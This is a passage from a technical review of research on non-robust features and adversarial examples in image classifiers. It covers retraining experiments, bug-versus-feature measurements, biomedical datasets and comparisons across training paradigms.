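Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features and trained a network on it that was still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and shows a black square (every value is −1) or a white one (every value is +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. A tenth of the labels are wrong. White values never start below 0.9 and black values never start above −0.9, so an ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.9 cannot flip the sign of any value. A simple linear classifier can therefore identify every square's color correctly under any such attack.

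Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares. The network was robust after a single pass through the training data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per value was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

The wrong labels explain the difference. Early in training, the network learns the sensible boundary between black and white. Later it has to classify a few white squares as black while still classifying nearly identical ones as white, so its output must change steeply over tiny distances. An attacker can exploit that steepness anywhere nearby. The pixel noise is also necessary, because without it the mislabeled squares would be exact copies of the correctly labeled ones, and no network could fit both.

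Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that standard networks stay robust on the squares when there is no label noise or overfitting, so the dataset still matters. They are right, though wrong labels are a different kind of defect from patterns that predict the class. The experiment on the squares shows that overfitting can produce adversarial examples by itself, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on photographs.

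They also expose a weakness in the formal definition of non-robust features. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust feature that agrees with it on every image in the distribution. For the squares, one such feature equals the average brightness on real squares but has the opposite sign on images just outside the range of the pixel noise. It predicts the label perfectly, but a tiny change to the image reverses its sign. Even the squares therefore have non-robust features by this definition, so the retraining experiments are a better guide.

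### Is the new classifier only copying the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a more mundane explanation of the retraining results. PGD altered the training images until a trained network predicted nearly every assigned label. Each pair of image and label therefore contains information about that network, and a new network trained on enough pairs may simply learn to imitate it, a process called distillation that researchers normally use on purpose.

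To show that the perturbations aren't needed, Wallace used unmodified images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data reached 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images and their incorrect labels scored 49.7% on the test set.

The training images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used it to label the pictures of clothes in FashionMNIST, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. Rescaling the clothing images to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits raised this to 94.5%.

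Engstrom and colleagues replied that their new classifiers can't be copying weights, because the experiments also work when the new network has a different architecture. They argued that the new network must be learning the features the first one uses, as they had hypothesized. They explained Wallace's CIFAR-10 result in the same way. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because it links green backgrounds with frogs. Training a new network on that mistake teaches it the same link, which often gives the right label.

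One of Wallace's examples fits the copying account better. It uses 32 random points in a square with random labels, so there is no pattern to discover. Wallace trained a small network to fit all 32, made an adversarial example from each, and trained a second network on those examples, using the wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. But the first network had memorised those points. On CIFAR-10, neither network had seen the test images, so memorised details could not have helped.

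Nakkiran's bugs are even harder to reconcile with pure copying. The attacked network predicts their labels, as it does for ordinary PGD images, yet training on them does not reproduce that network's decisions. Engstrom and colleagues also argued that enough labeled points can determine a linear classifier, but not necessarily a deep network, which is far more flexible.

Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial attack. For example, it can learn to use a green background, which is a fairly robust feature, from mislabeled photographs. The evidence for non-robust features comes from the shifted-target result in particular.

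### Why learning from perturbations works

Kumano and colleagues analysed the effect mathematically for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. They assumed that the N training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly orthogonal, which means that no two of them have much in common as lists of numbers. According to an earlier theorem, such a network, if trained for long enough, classifies a new image z by the sign of

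F(z) = Σₖ λₖ yₖ⟨xₖ, z⟩.

The inner product ⟨xₖ, z⟩ measures how similar the two images are, and the λₖ are positive weights. In effect, the network adds up how much z resembles the training images of one class and subtracts how much it resembles those of the other.

The attack that changes F fastest within an ℓ2 budget ε is

η = ±ε · Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ / ‖Σₖ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖,

with the sign depending on the target class. So the perturbation may look like noise, but it is a faint composite of the whole training set, with the target class added and the other class subtracted.

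A second network trained on the perturbed images with their new labels classifies z by the sign of a sum of two terms. The first term comes from the original images with their new, mostly misleading labels. The second comes from the perturbations and equals F(z) times a positive constant that grows with ε. If the second term is larger in magnitude, the new network makes the same decision as the old one.

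With random labels, the contributions to the misleading term largely cancel. If the test image z weakly resembles all the training images, and each image has d pixel values, the misleading term is at most of order d/N, while the perturbation term is of order d/√N. The perturbation term is therefore larger when there are enough training images. The exception is a test image that strongly resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest, because the wrong labels on those few can determine the outcome.

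This proof only covers very small budgets, with ε of order √(d/N). Budgets in practice are of order √d, which is more than 200 times larger for 50,000 training images. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes this limit and the assumption of orthogonal images, but requires the number of hidden units to grow at least with the square of d. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images plus a small remainder, and images similar to the attacked one get more weight. The old and new networks agree on inputs that lie far enough from both decision boundaries, if the main terms of their outputs have the same sign. A higher input dimension always makes this easier, while larger perturbations, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

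Wallace and Ilyas and colleagues agree that perturbations carry information about the classes that a new network can extract, and these results support that. They do less to settle whether the features are brittle. Kumano and colleagues set that question aside in their first paper. A faint composite of all the plane images might well include some blue sky, which would be leakage of the kind Goh measured. Their main result in that paper also assumes random labels. For labels that are always flipped, they had to add the assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

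The theory also describes only pixel-level features, because the networks are so shallow. Kumano and colleagues' experiments in the first paper hint at what this leaves out. They added perturbations to pure random noise, so the training images contained no objects. Classifiers trained on the noise recognised 28% to 33% of real handwritten digits, well above chance. On CIFAR-10 their accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%, although a classifier had learned a great deal from the same kinds of perturbation on real photographs. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural photographs for a classifier to learn features that carry over.

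### How often do ordinary attacks exploit bugs?

Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to find bugs reliably, which leaves open how often plain PGD finds them. Crawford and colleagues measured this with an ensemble. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. They computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the average outputs for the original and attacked images, which is zero when the two sets of class probabilities are identical. They divided this distance by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes.

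A score of 1 means the attack changed the ensemble's output as much as replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat would. A score near 0 means the attack fooled one network but barely changed the outputs of the others, so it was probably a bug. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, with standard training and with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method discussed below. "Bug share" is the share of successful attacks that score below 0.10.

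| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, standard | Bug share, standard | Robust accuracy, sharpness-aware | Bug share, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget look like bugs, but almost none do at 8/255. The share that look like bugs falls more slowly on SVHN, the house-number dataset, where it drops for a standard network from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

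Crawford and colleagues also checked that attacks with low scores depend on the quirks of one network. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images, as had been done to images during the network's training. Images made with ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which returned to their original class.

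The exact shares depend on the cutoff. At 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks score below 0.10 but only 23.1% score below 0.01, and Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum. The figures may also understate the number of bugs, because all five networks share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure. These could give every network the same flaw, for instance through superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. An attack on that flaw would get a high score even though it uses no predictive pattern.

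### Removing bugs without making features robust

If bugs are a separate weakness, it should be possible to reduce them without removing the non-robust features. Sharpness-aware minimization appears to do this. Standard training lowers the loss at the network's current weights, while sharpness-aware minimization lowers the worst loss that any small change to those weights could cause. This favors solutions around which the loss is fairly flat. Adversarial training also lowers a worst-case loss, but the changes are to the image instead of the weights. Other researchers had noticed this similarity and had seen that networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization are modestly robust. They had suggested that the method encourages networks to learn more robust features.

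Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation improved robustness by reducing the share of bugs, without making the features harder to disturb. It cut the bug share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy by about 13 points. On SVHN, the bug share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%. To test how easily the features could be disturbed, they ran an attack that followed the gradients of the ensemble to find the smallest change that fooled the network under test. On CIFAR-10, the average change had an ℓ2 norm of 0.38 with both standard training and sharpness-aware minimisation, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

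Plots of the loss around attacked images suggest why the method works on bugs. The loss for the attacker's class forms a narrow pit around a bug, so a small random change can move the image out of it. When an attack uses predictive features, the loss around the image is about as flat as it is around a natural photograph.

The average ℓ2 change of 0.38 also helps explain why the original retraining experiments worked. Ilyas and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 change of 0.5, which is enough to alter predictive features in a typical image. The corresponding ℓ∞ average is 0.013, or about 3.3/255, close to the budget at which attacks on the standard network start exploiting features instead of bugs.

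With a cut-off of 0.10, non-robust features therefore account for roughly a third of successful PGD attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at 1/255, 60% at 3/255, 85% at 5/255 and nearly all of them at 8/255. The share is lower for robust networks. An adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of images correctly at 8/255, and 36.6% of the successful attacks on it scored as bugs. At 32/255, almost every attack succeeded and only 3.5% of them scored as bugs.

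These are shares of the attacks that PGD finds, and PGD tends to follow the strongest gradient, which at larger budgets leads to predictive features. The bugs still exist at larger budgets, since any bug within 3/255 of an image is also within 8/255 of it, and at 8/255 Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of images. So a standard network is vulnerable to both kinds of attack on almost every image at that budget, and a defence against only one of them will fail. The network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation had far fewer bugs at small budgets, but at 8/255 it still classified only 0.6% of images correctly.

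## Does every standard dataset contain non-robust features?

The answer depends on what "contain" means. In the weakest sense, some function of the image must meet the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. In a stronger sense, an ordinary network must be able to learn from such features alone and still classify new images better than chance. In the strongest sense, such features must account for much of the accuracy that ordinary classifiers reach.

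### Why every dataset meets the formal definition

Nakkiran called the definition by Ilyas and colleagues vacuous because every distribution meets it, as a short construction proves. We therefore learn nothing about a dataset's structure by knowing that it meets the definition.

Let f be a robust feature. For each image x with label y, let r(x) be the lowest value of y·f(x+δ) that an attacker can reach with a perturbation δ within the budget. The robust usefulness of f is the average of r(x), written γ, which is above zero because f is robust.

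Next, pick a set N of inputs that never occur in the data, although every image has a member of N very close to it. Stored photographs make this easy. Their brightness values are whole numbers, so an input with a value of 120.001 never occurs, but it is only a thousandth of a step away from one that can. Let N contain every input with at least one fractional value. (For data spread smoothly over continuous values, N can be the points whose coordinates are all rational numbers. They have probability zero, and some lie arbitrarily close to any given point.)

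Now define a feature g that equals f outside N and −f inside N.

- On the data, g and f agree, so they are equally useful: E[y·g(x)] = E[y·f(x)] ≥ γ > 0.
- An attacker can move each image x to a nearby point x+δ in N. There, y·g(x+δ) = −y·f(x+δ), which is at most −r(x). The robust usefulness of g is therefore at most −γ, which is below zero.

So g is useful and non-robust, however small the budget. If a dataset has no robust features at some budget, its useful features are non-robust, unless their robust usefulness is exactly zero. Any dataset whose labels are at all predictable therefore contains non-robust features under this definition.

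Nobody expects a network to learn g, which in effect checks for fractional brightness values. Counting only the functions that networks learn would exclude g, but whether a dataset contains non-robust features would then depend on the network as well as the data. Nakkiran wanted a definition that depends only on the geometry of the distribution, not on a family of classifiers or a particular training sample, but knew of no satisfactory one.

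Goh's mixture of a robust useful feature and a brittle useless one is less artificial, because a network could easily learn it. Suppose two linear features, p and q, are uncorrelated and have unit variance and orthogonal weight vectors. Feature p has usefulness 0.6 and a brittleness ratio ‖a‖∗/s of 1. Feature q has usefulness 0 and a ratio of 20. The mixture 0.8p + 0.6q also has unit variance. Its usefulness is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and its ratio is √(0.8² + 12²), or about 12. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.48 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.72, so it counts as non-robust. All its usefulness comes from p, which is robust at that budget (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5). Nearly all its brittleness comes from q.

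Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in reply to Goh that such mixtures cannot explain the shifted-target result. Goh accepts that the experiment distinguishes the mixtures from features that are predictive on their own, but says that how to define the difference is still an open problem. Until someone solves it, the way to find out whether a dataset has non-robust features that are predictive on their own is to train a network on them.

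### Which datasets have passed the retraining test?

Ilyas and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. In their first paper on learning from perturbations, Kumano and colleagues added MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), and tested CIFAR-10 again with three kinds of attack. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) added five of the MedMNIST datasets.

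The table gives the accuracy of the retrained classifiers on unmodified test images. The Restricted ImageNet row and the CIFAR-10 row with a budget of 0.5 come from Ilyas and colleagues. The other CIFAR-10 rows and the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rows come from Kumano and colleagues, and the rest come from Mouton and colleagues. An ℓ0 attack limits how many pixels change, so it can change a few pixels by a lot.

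| Dataset | Attack norm and budget | Random targets | Shifted targets | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 63.3% | 43.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 77.2% | 51.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 10% |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 87.9% | 64.4% | 11% (58% for always "dog") |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 10% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 89.1% | 10.3% | 10% |
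| MNIST | ℓ0 | 28.4% | 0.71% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ | 61.4% | 22.9% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ0 | 10.5% | 1.31% | 10% |
| PathMNIST | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.24% | – | 11% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 81.62% | – | 50% |
| OctMNIST | ℓ∞, 4/255 | well above guessing | – | 25% |
| OrganSMNIST | ℓ∞, 4/255 | well above guessing | – | 9% |
| BreastMNIST | ℓ∞, 4/255 | well above guessing | – | 50% |

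With shifted targets, a classifier that learned only robust features would almost never be right, so its accuracy should be near zero, not the 10% expected from guessing. The 0.71% accuracy on MNIST under the ℓ0 attack is consistent with this. The 10.3% under the ℓ∞ attack is about what guessing would give, but it is well above zero, so that classifier may have learned some non-robust features too. Under the ℓ2 attack, accuracy is clearly above 10% on all four datasets tested with shifted targets.

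Ilyas and colleagues drew their random targets from all ten classes, while Kumano and colleagues excluded each image's own class. In Kumano and colleagues' random-target sets, the original robust features are therefore slightly negatively correlated with the new labels, which counteracts leakage a little but doesn't rule it out.

The one outright failure with random targets is Fashion-MNIST under the ℓ0 attack. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few changed pixels can't overwrite clothes that fill much of the picture. In support of this, when they put ℓ0 perturbations on random noise instead of clothes, the new classifier recognised 26.2% of real clothes. The perturbations did carry information about the classes, then, but the clothes probably masked it.

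Training on perturbed noise instead of photographs also avoids the problem that a photograph relabelled "horse" might have a horse in the background, but it does not remove the leakage that Goh measured, because a perturbation can contain a faint robust pattern whatever image it is added to.

The evidence for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, comes from a different construction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt images to match the last-layer values of a standard network, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their control set. A network trained on the rebuilt images with their labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy of one trained on the original images. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the network clearly learned something from the rebuilt images. But this construction does not separate robust features from non-robust ones, so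 it gives weaker evidence than a shifted-target set would.

The evidence on SVHN, the house-number set, is also indirect, since it comes from the ensemble comparison by Crawford and colleagues.

Text needs a different notion of a small change, because words can't be altered by tiny numerical amounts. Attackers usually swap words for near-synonyms. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes a defence for BERT, a pretrained language model, that adds a layer meant to filter out non-robust features. Against TextFooler, a word-swapping attack, the layer raised accuracy from 2.7% to 37.1%. The model also gave more weight to words that agreed with the overall sentiment of the sentence. Both results are consistent with ordinary text classifiers relying on non-robust features. They do not show that a classifier could learn from those features alone,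 since the layer could also help by removing noise.

All the networks in the table are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Mouton and colleagues expect vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to behave similarly, but did not test this. The table provides no evidence about audio, tabular or malware data, or about models pretrained on images from the web.

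### Biomedical images

The biomedical study by Mouton and colleagues is the broadest single extension of the retraining test. They also measured what classifiers lose when training discourages non-robust features. They used tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST), and resized all the images from 64 to 32 pixels a side.

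For each dataset, they trained a WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet, in the standard way. They took the training images it classified correctly and attacked each one towards a randomly chosen class, using 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a new WideResNet on the attacked images, labelled with their target classes. They chose the training settings by comparing 32 runs per dataset on validation images, without using the test set. They used no pretrained networks, because these would have brought in features from other data.

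The figures below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on each class. A classifier therefore can't score well by always naming the most common class, a problem that complicates the Restricted ImageNet figures. On PathMNIST, the classifier trained on attacked images scored 59.24%, compared with 88.55% for standard training on the original images. On PneumoniaMNIST, the classifier trained on attacked images scored 81.62%. All five classifiers did much better than guessing.

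Mouton and colleagues attribute these scores entirely to non-robust features, but random targets don't rule out the possibility that robust features leaked into the perturbations and explain some of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Goh traced at least 13.5 points of above-chance accuracy to leakage. Subtracting a similar amount from the PathMNIST score would still leave it far above the 11% baseline, but Goh's figure is a lower bound, and we can't confidently apply it to tissue slides.

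The two-class sets need particular care. If the robust features have no correlation with the new label, as Mouton and colleagues say, the random draw must sometimes pick an image's own class. With two classes, about half the images then keep their correct label and the other half get the wrong one, so the original content of the images still gives no net help. But the network needs to find only one faint difference between the classes, and a single leaked robust feature could be enough. Attacking every X-ray towards the other class and swapping all the labels would make a shifted-target set, which would settle whether leaked robust features explain the result.

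Mouton and colleagues also trained classifiers to rely mainly on robust features. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on that image and on its attacked version. They gave the penalty a weight of 5 and used the same 4/255 budget. The table shows the balanced accuracy of these classifiers on unmodified test images and under AutoAttack.

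| Dataset | Unmodified images | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| PathMNIST | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| BreastMNIST | 74.75% | 64.79% |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| OctMNIST | 72.60% | 59.00% |

Under the same attack, the standard classifiers and those trained on attacked images got essentially nothing right, though one standard classifier got a single ultrasound image right. On unmodified images, however, standard training was the most accurate on every dataset. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on these images by about 2 to 12.5 points across the five datasets, including 12.5 points on PathMNIST and 10.3 on OctMNIST, where standard training reached 82.90%.

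The ranking changed on MedMNIST-C, a version of the test sets with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. Adversarial training gave the best results on four of the five corrupted sets, all except PneumoniaMNIST. On corrupted PathMNIST images, balanced accuracy was 24.89% with standard training and 45.78% with adversarial training. On corrupted OctMNIST images, it was 27.72% and 60.90%, respectively.

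Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard classifiers' collapse to non-robust features. Most of the classifiers trained on attacked images fell in the same way, to only slightly above guessing, which supports this explanation. On PneumoniaMNIST, though, the classifier trained on attacked images still did well under corruption. Its features may be brittle against an attacker yet survive ordinary blur and noise, because an attacker searches for the most damaging change, while ordinary blur and noise aren't chosen to fool the classifier. Robust features leaking into the training images would also explain the result. The classifier's zero accuracy under AutoAttack does not rule out leakage, because a classifier that uses both robust and non-robust features can still be easy to fool.

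Neither kind of training included examples of the corruptions. Mouton and colleagues point out that adding them might narrow the gap. Images from another hospital would be a more realistic test than artificial blur. Mouton and colleagues did check whether the main results depended on the budget. At 8/255, the adversarially trained classifiers became slightly less accurate on unmodified images. The accuracy of the classifiers trained on attacked images rose a little on some datasets and fell by more on others, but stayed well above guessing.

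### Evidence that needs no attack

All these experiments use an attack or a trained network to pick out the features. Goh instead looked for non-robust features directly in the CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. The data's principal directions give uncorrelated linear features, each a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh plotted the usefulness of each feature against its robustness under an ℓ2 attack.

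No single direction in the plot was both useful and non-robust, because the non-robust high-frequency directions were less useful. This would be evidence against non-robust features if networks had to rely on one pattern at a time.

But a classifier can add many weak patterns together. Goh took all the directions below a chosen level of robustness, set each one's sign so that it correlated positively with the label, and summed them. The sum is useful even though each direction is nearly useless on its own. To see why, suppose k uncorrelated features each have usefulness u and standard deviation s. Their contributions to the correct answer add up to k·u·s, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only to s·√k because the features are uncorrelated. Dividing the first by the second gives the sum a usefulness of u·√k. With 900 features of usefulness 0.02 each, the sum has usefulness 0.6.

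The summed feature is no more robust than its parts. The weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, so their sum has ℓ2 length √k. Dividing by the spread s·√k gives a brittleness ratio of 1/s, the same as for each part. If s is 0.1, the ratio is 10, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can lower the feature by 1, which takes its robust usefulness from 0.6 to −0.4. This calculation doesn't require using a network, running an attack or relabelling data, so it is the clearest evidence that a standard dataset has useful non-robust features that are more than a technicality. It covers only linear features and only two classes.

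Deep networks can also use high-frequency detail to classify images from the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. In one experiment, researchers trained and tested a classifier on images put through an extreme high-pass filter, which removes everything except the finest variations in brightness. The filtered images look like plain grey rectangles to people, but the classifier named the correct class for 50% of them, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

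This does not quite prove that the features are non-robust, because the experiment did not attack them, but there is good reason to think that many are. An attacker can erase a pattern too faint to see with a faint change, and add the pattern of a different class with another change of about the same size. If both changes together fit within the attack budget, the attacker can replace everything the classifier uses. A related experiment added waves of different frequencies to test images. A standard classifier performed well with low-frequency waves and poorly with medium- and high-frequency ones, so networks trained on ordinary images do respond to those frequencies.

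However, the grey rectangles contain patterns that become visible when researchers raise the contrast. Some of what the classifier learned may therefore be ordinary outlines that a person would recognise if they were less faint. A pattern that is too faint for people to see may still be related to the object. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the result because it fits their view that networks use predictive patterns even when people can't make sense of them.

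### Does the amount vary between datasets?

The retraining scores in the table depend heavily on the network and the attack, so they are a poor basis for ranking datasets. With random-target training on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues got 63.3% using a ResNet-50, and Kumano and colleagues got 77.1% using a WideResNet, both under ℓ2 attacks. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between datasets.

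MNIST and Fashion-MNIST allow a fairer comparison because both have ten classes and 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, and Kumano and colleagues used the same six-layer network for both. With shifted targets, MNIST gave higher accuracy than Fashion-MNIST under the ℓ2 attack (38.4% against 25.1%) but lower accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack (10.3% against 22.9%). The content of the images therefore matters even when their size and the number of classes are the same. However, a single number can't measure how much non-robust information a dataset holds, because the order of two datasets can change with the norm.

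Crawford and colleagues compared datasets by the size of the change needed to alter predictive features. For a standard network, the average change was 0.38 in ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on SVHN. In ℓ∞ norm, the averages were about 3.3/255 and 5.4/255. Both datasets have ten classes and images of the same size, so the features of house numbers seem to be sturdier than those of animals and vehicles, plausibly because digits are bold shapes. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the variation between images was large and the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-50, while the SVHN network was a smaller ResNet-18.

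In theory, higher resolution should make non-robust features easier to learn from. In their second paper, Kumano and colleagues worked out when a classifier trained on perturbations agrees with the original one. If the perturbation grows at the usual rate and the classifier trains on perturbations alone, the main terms in their formulas grow in proportion to the number of input values, while the thresholds these terms must exceed do not.

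An experiment in their first paper shows how strong the effect can be. They trained a network on artificial inputs, used that network to make perturbations, and added these to 10,000 samples of random noise. A second network trained on the perturbed noise classified the original inputs with 63% accuracy when each input had 100 values, 80% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Training on noise without perturbations gave about 50%.

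However, the original inputs in that experiment were random noise with random labels. They contained no pattern that could help to classify new inputs, so the second network had recovered what the first one had memorised. More input values let perturbations carry more information, whether that information is a real pattern in the data or an accident of the training set. The experiment does not measure how resolution affects the number of useful non-robust features in real images.

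Comparing the real datasets doesn't settle whether image size matters either. Restricted ImageNet has much larger images than CIFAR-10, and its retraining scores are higher. An ℓ2 budget of 3 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, allows an average change of about 2.0 brightness steps per value, compared with 2.3 for CIFAR-10, so a larger allowance per value can't explain the higher scores. But Restricted ImageNet also has broader classes and far more images of dogs than of any other class, and either difference could raise the scores.

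The effect of the number of classes is just as hard to isolate. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and its rebuilt images preserved 64.5% of the original accuracy. In Ilyas and colleagues' control experiment on CIFAR-10, the figure was 92% when they started from photographs and 48% when they started from noise. Changing the starting image alone made a difference of 44 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between Tiny-ImageNet and either CIFAR-10 result. To measure the effect of resolution or class count, researchers would have to vary it within one dataset while keeping the network, the number of images and the attack fixed.

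### How much of the accuracy depends on them?

A high retraining score shows that non-robust features are sufficient for some level of accuracy, but not that they are necessary, because robust features in the same image may carry the same information. On PneumoniaMNIST, the classifier trained on attacked images scored 81.62% and the adversarially trained one scored 83.68%. If the two had used entirely separate information, a classifier using both kinds of features should score far higher than either. Standard training can use both kinds, but it didn't beat adversarial training by more than about 12 points on any of the five datasets.

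MNIST is the clearest example of a dataset with useful non-robust features that ordinary classifiers can do almost entirely without. A network trained on a shifted-target set can recognise 38.4% of digits, so the features are useful. But *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that adversarial training on MNIST reaches high accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, with test error close to training error. On CIFAR-10, the same approach leaves a large gap between the two. Thick strokes on a plain background are apparently enough to identify a digit, while the robust features in a small photograph are harder to learn from the available images.

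The accuracy lost in adversarial training is only a rough measure of what non-robust features contribute. It can overstate their contribution, because adversarial training is a harder problem and may leave robust features poorly learned. It can also understate how much a standard classifier relies on non-robust features, because the classifier may use them even when robust ones are available. The standard biomedical classifiers lost essentially all their accuracy under attack, although robust features could have given them most of their standard accuracy.

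Non-robust features do not always add much accuracy beyond what robust features could supply. They add very little on MNIST, while on PathMNIST they may add as much as 12 points. Convolutional networks can still learn useful non-robust features from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, where shifted targets rule out leakage as the explanation, and probably from the five biomedical datasets. These datasets range from pen strokes to tissue slides, so it is reasonable to expect such features in most image classification datasets, though nobody can yet predict the amount from the resolution or the number of classes.

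## Do non-robust features belong to the data or to the way networks learn?

The retraining experiments don't show whether a different learner could have classified the same photographs accurately without relying on brittle patterns. If no learner could, the problem is in the data, and engineers need different data or a training objective that gives up some accuracy for robustness. But if such a classifier exists and ordinary training fails to find it, engineers should change the network or the training procedure instead.

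### Do other kinds of training use the same features?

Li and colleagues compared networks with different training objectives. They noted that a classifier can learn to rely on a patch stamped on every training image of one class, because the patch predicts the label even though it is unrelated to the object. They argued that a real feature should also help networks that learn from images without labels, and tested this with three such methods.

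- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph, such as two different crops.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to restore images after random noise has corrupted them.

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet from the last-layer values of supervised networks. For the non-robust versions, they limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so the added patterns should be more purely non-robust than those in Ilyas and colleagues' control set. They trained each kind of network on each version, froze it, fitted a linear classifier to its internal values and measured the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images.

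Some methods do worse than others even on ordinary photographs, so Li and colleagues divided by that baseline:

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered images / accuracy after training on the originals.

They then took the lowest value over the four paradigms (supervised learning and the three above). On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet they report 0.672 and 0.134, but the second figure should be at most 0.074, the value they report for contrastive learning. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work within one paradigm, not real features.

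The results support a weaker conclusion, that each kind of training, not just supervised learning, seems to have brittle features of its own. The altered images contain only patterns that supervised networks respond to, because their features came from a supervised network. A low score for a contrastive network shows that it relies on other patterns, which may be just as brittle. In an appendix, Li and colleagues extracted non-robust CIFAR-10 features from a contrastive network, starting from photographs. With these features, a new contrastive network reached 41.8% accuracy and a supervised one only 22.2%. With features from a diffusion model, starting from noise, a new diffusion model reached 31.1% and a supervised network 14.1%.

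Calling non-robust features "shortcuts" also understates how useful they were to networks trained with other objectives. The contrastive network kept 43.3% of its normal accuracy on the non-robust CIFAR-10 images. If its normal accuracy is about 78.5%, the figure in Li and colleagues' attack experiments, it classified 34% of those images correctly, more than three times the rate expected from guessing. Training with labels also rewards a network for detecting faint patterns in a way the other objectives don't. For example, a network trained to fill in missing patches can ignore changes of about two brightness steps with very little increase in its error.

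Attacks also transferred poorly between paradigms in these experiments, even between two ResNet-50s, while they transferred well between supervised networks of different designs. Part of this gap came from how the attack was built. Attacking the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's output for an image away from its original value, lowered it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between paradigms is not absolute.

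So the training objective influences which brittle patterns a network uses. That counts against the idea that every learner will use the same non-robust features in the data, but it does not show that the patterns are absent from the data.

### Brittle patterns as pieces of robust ones

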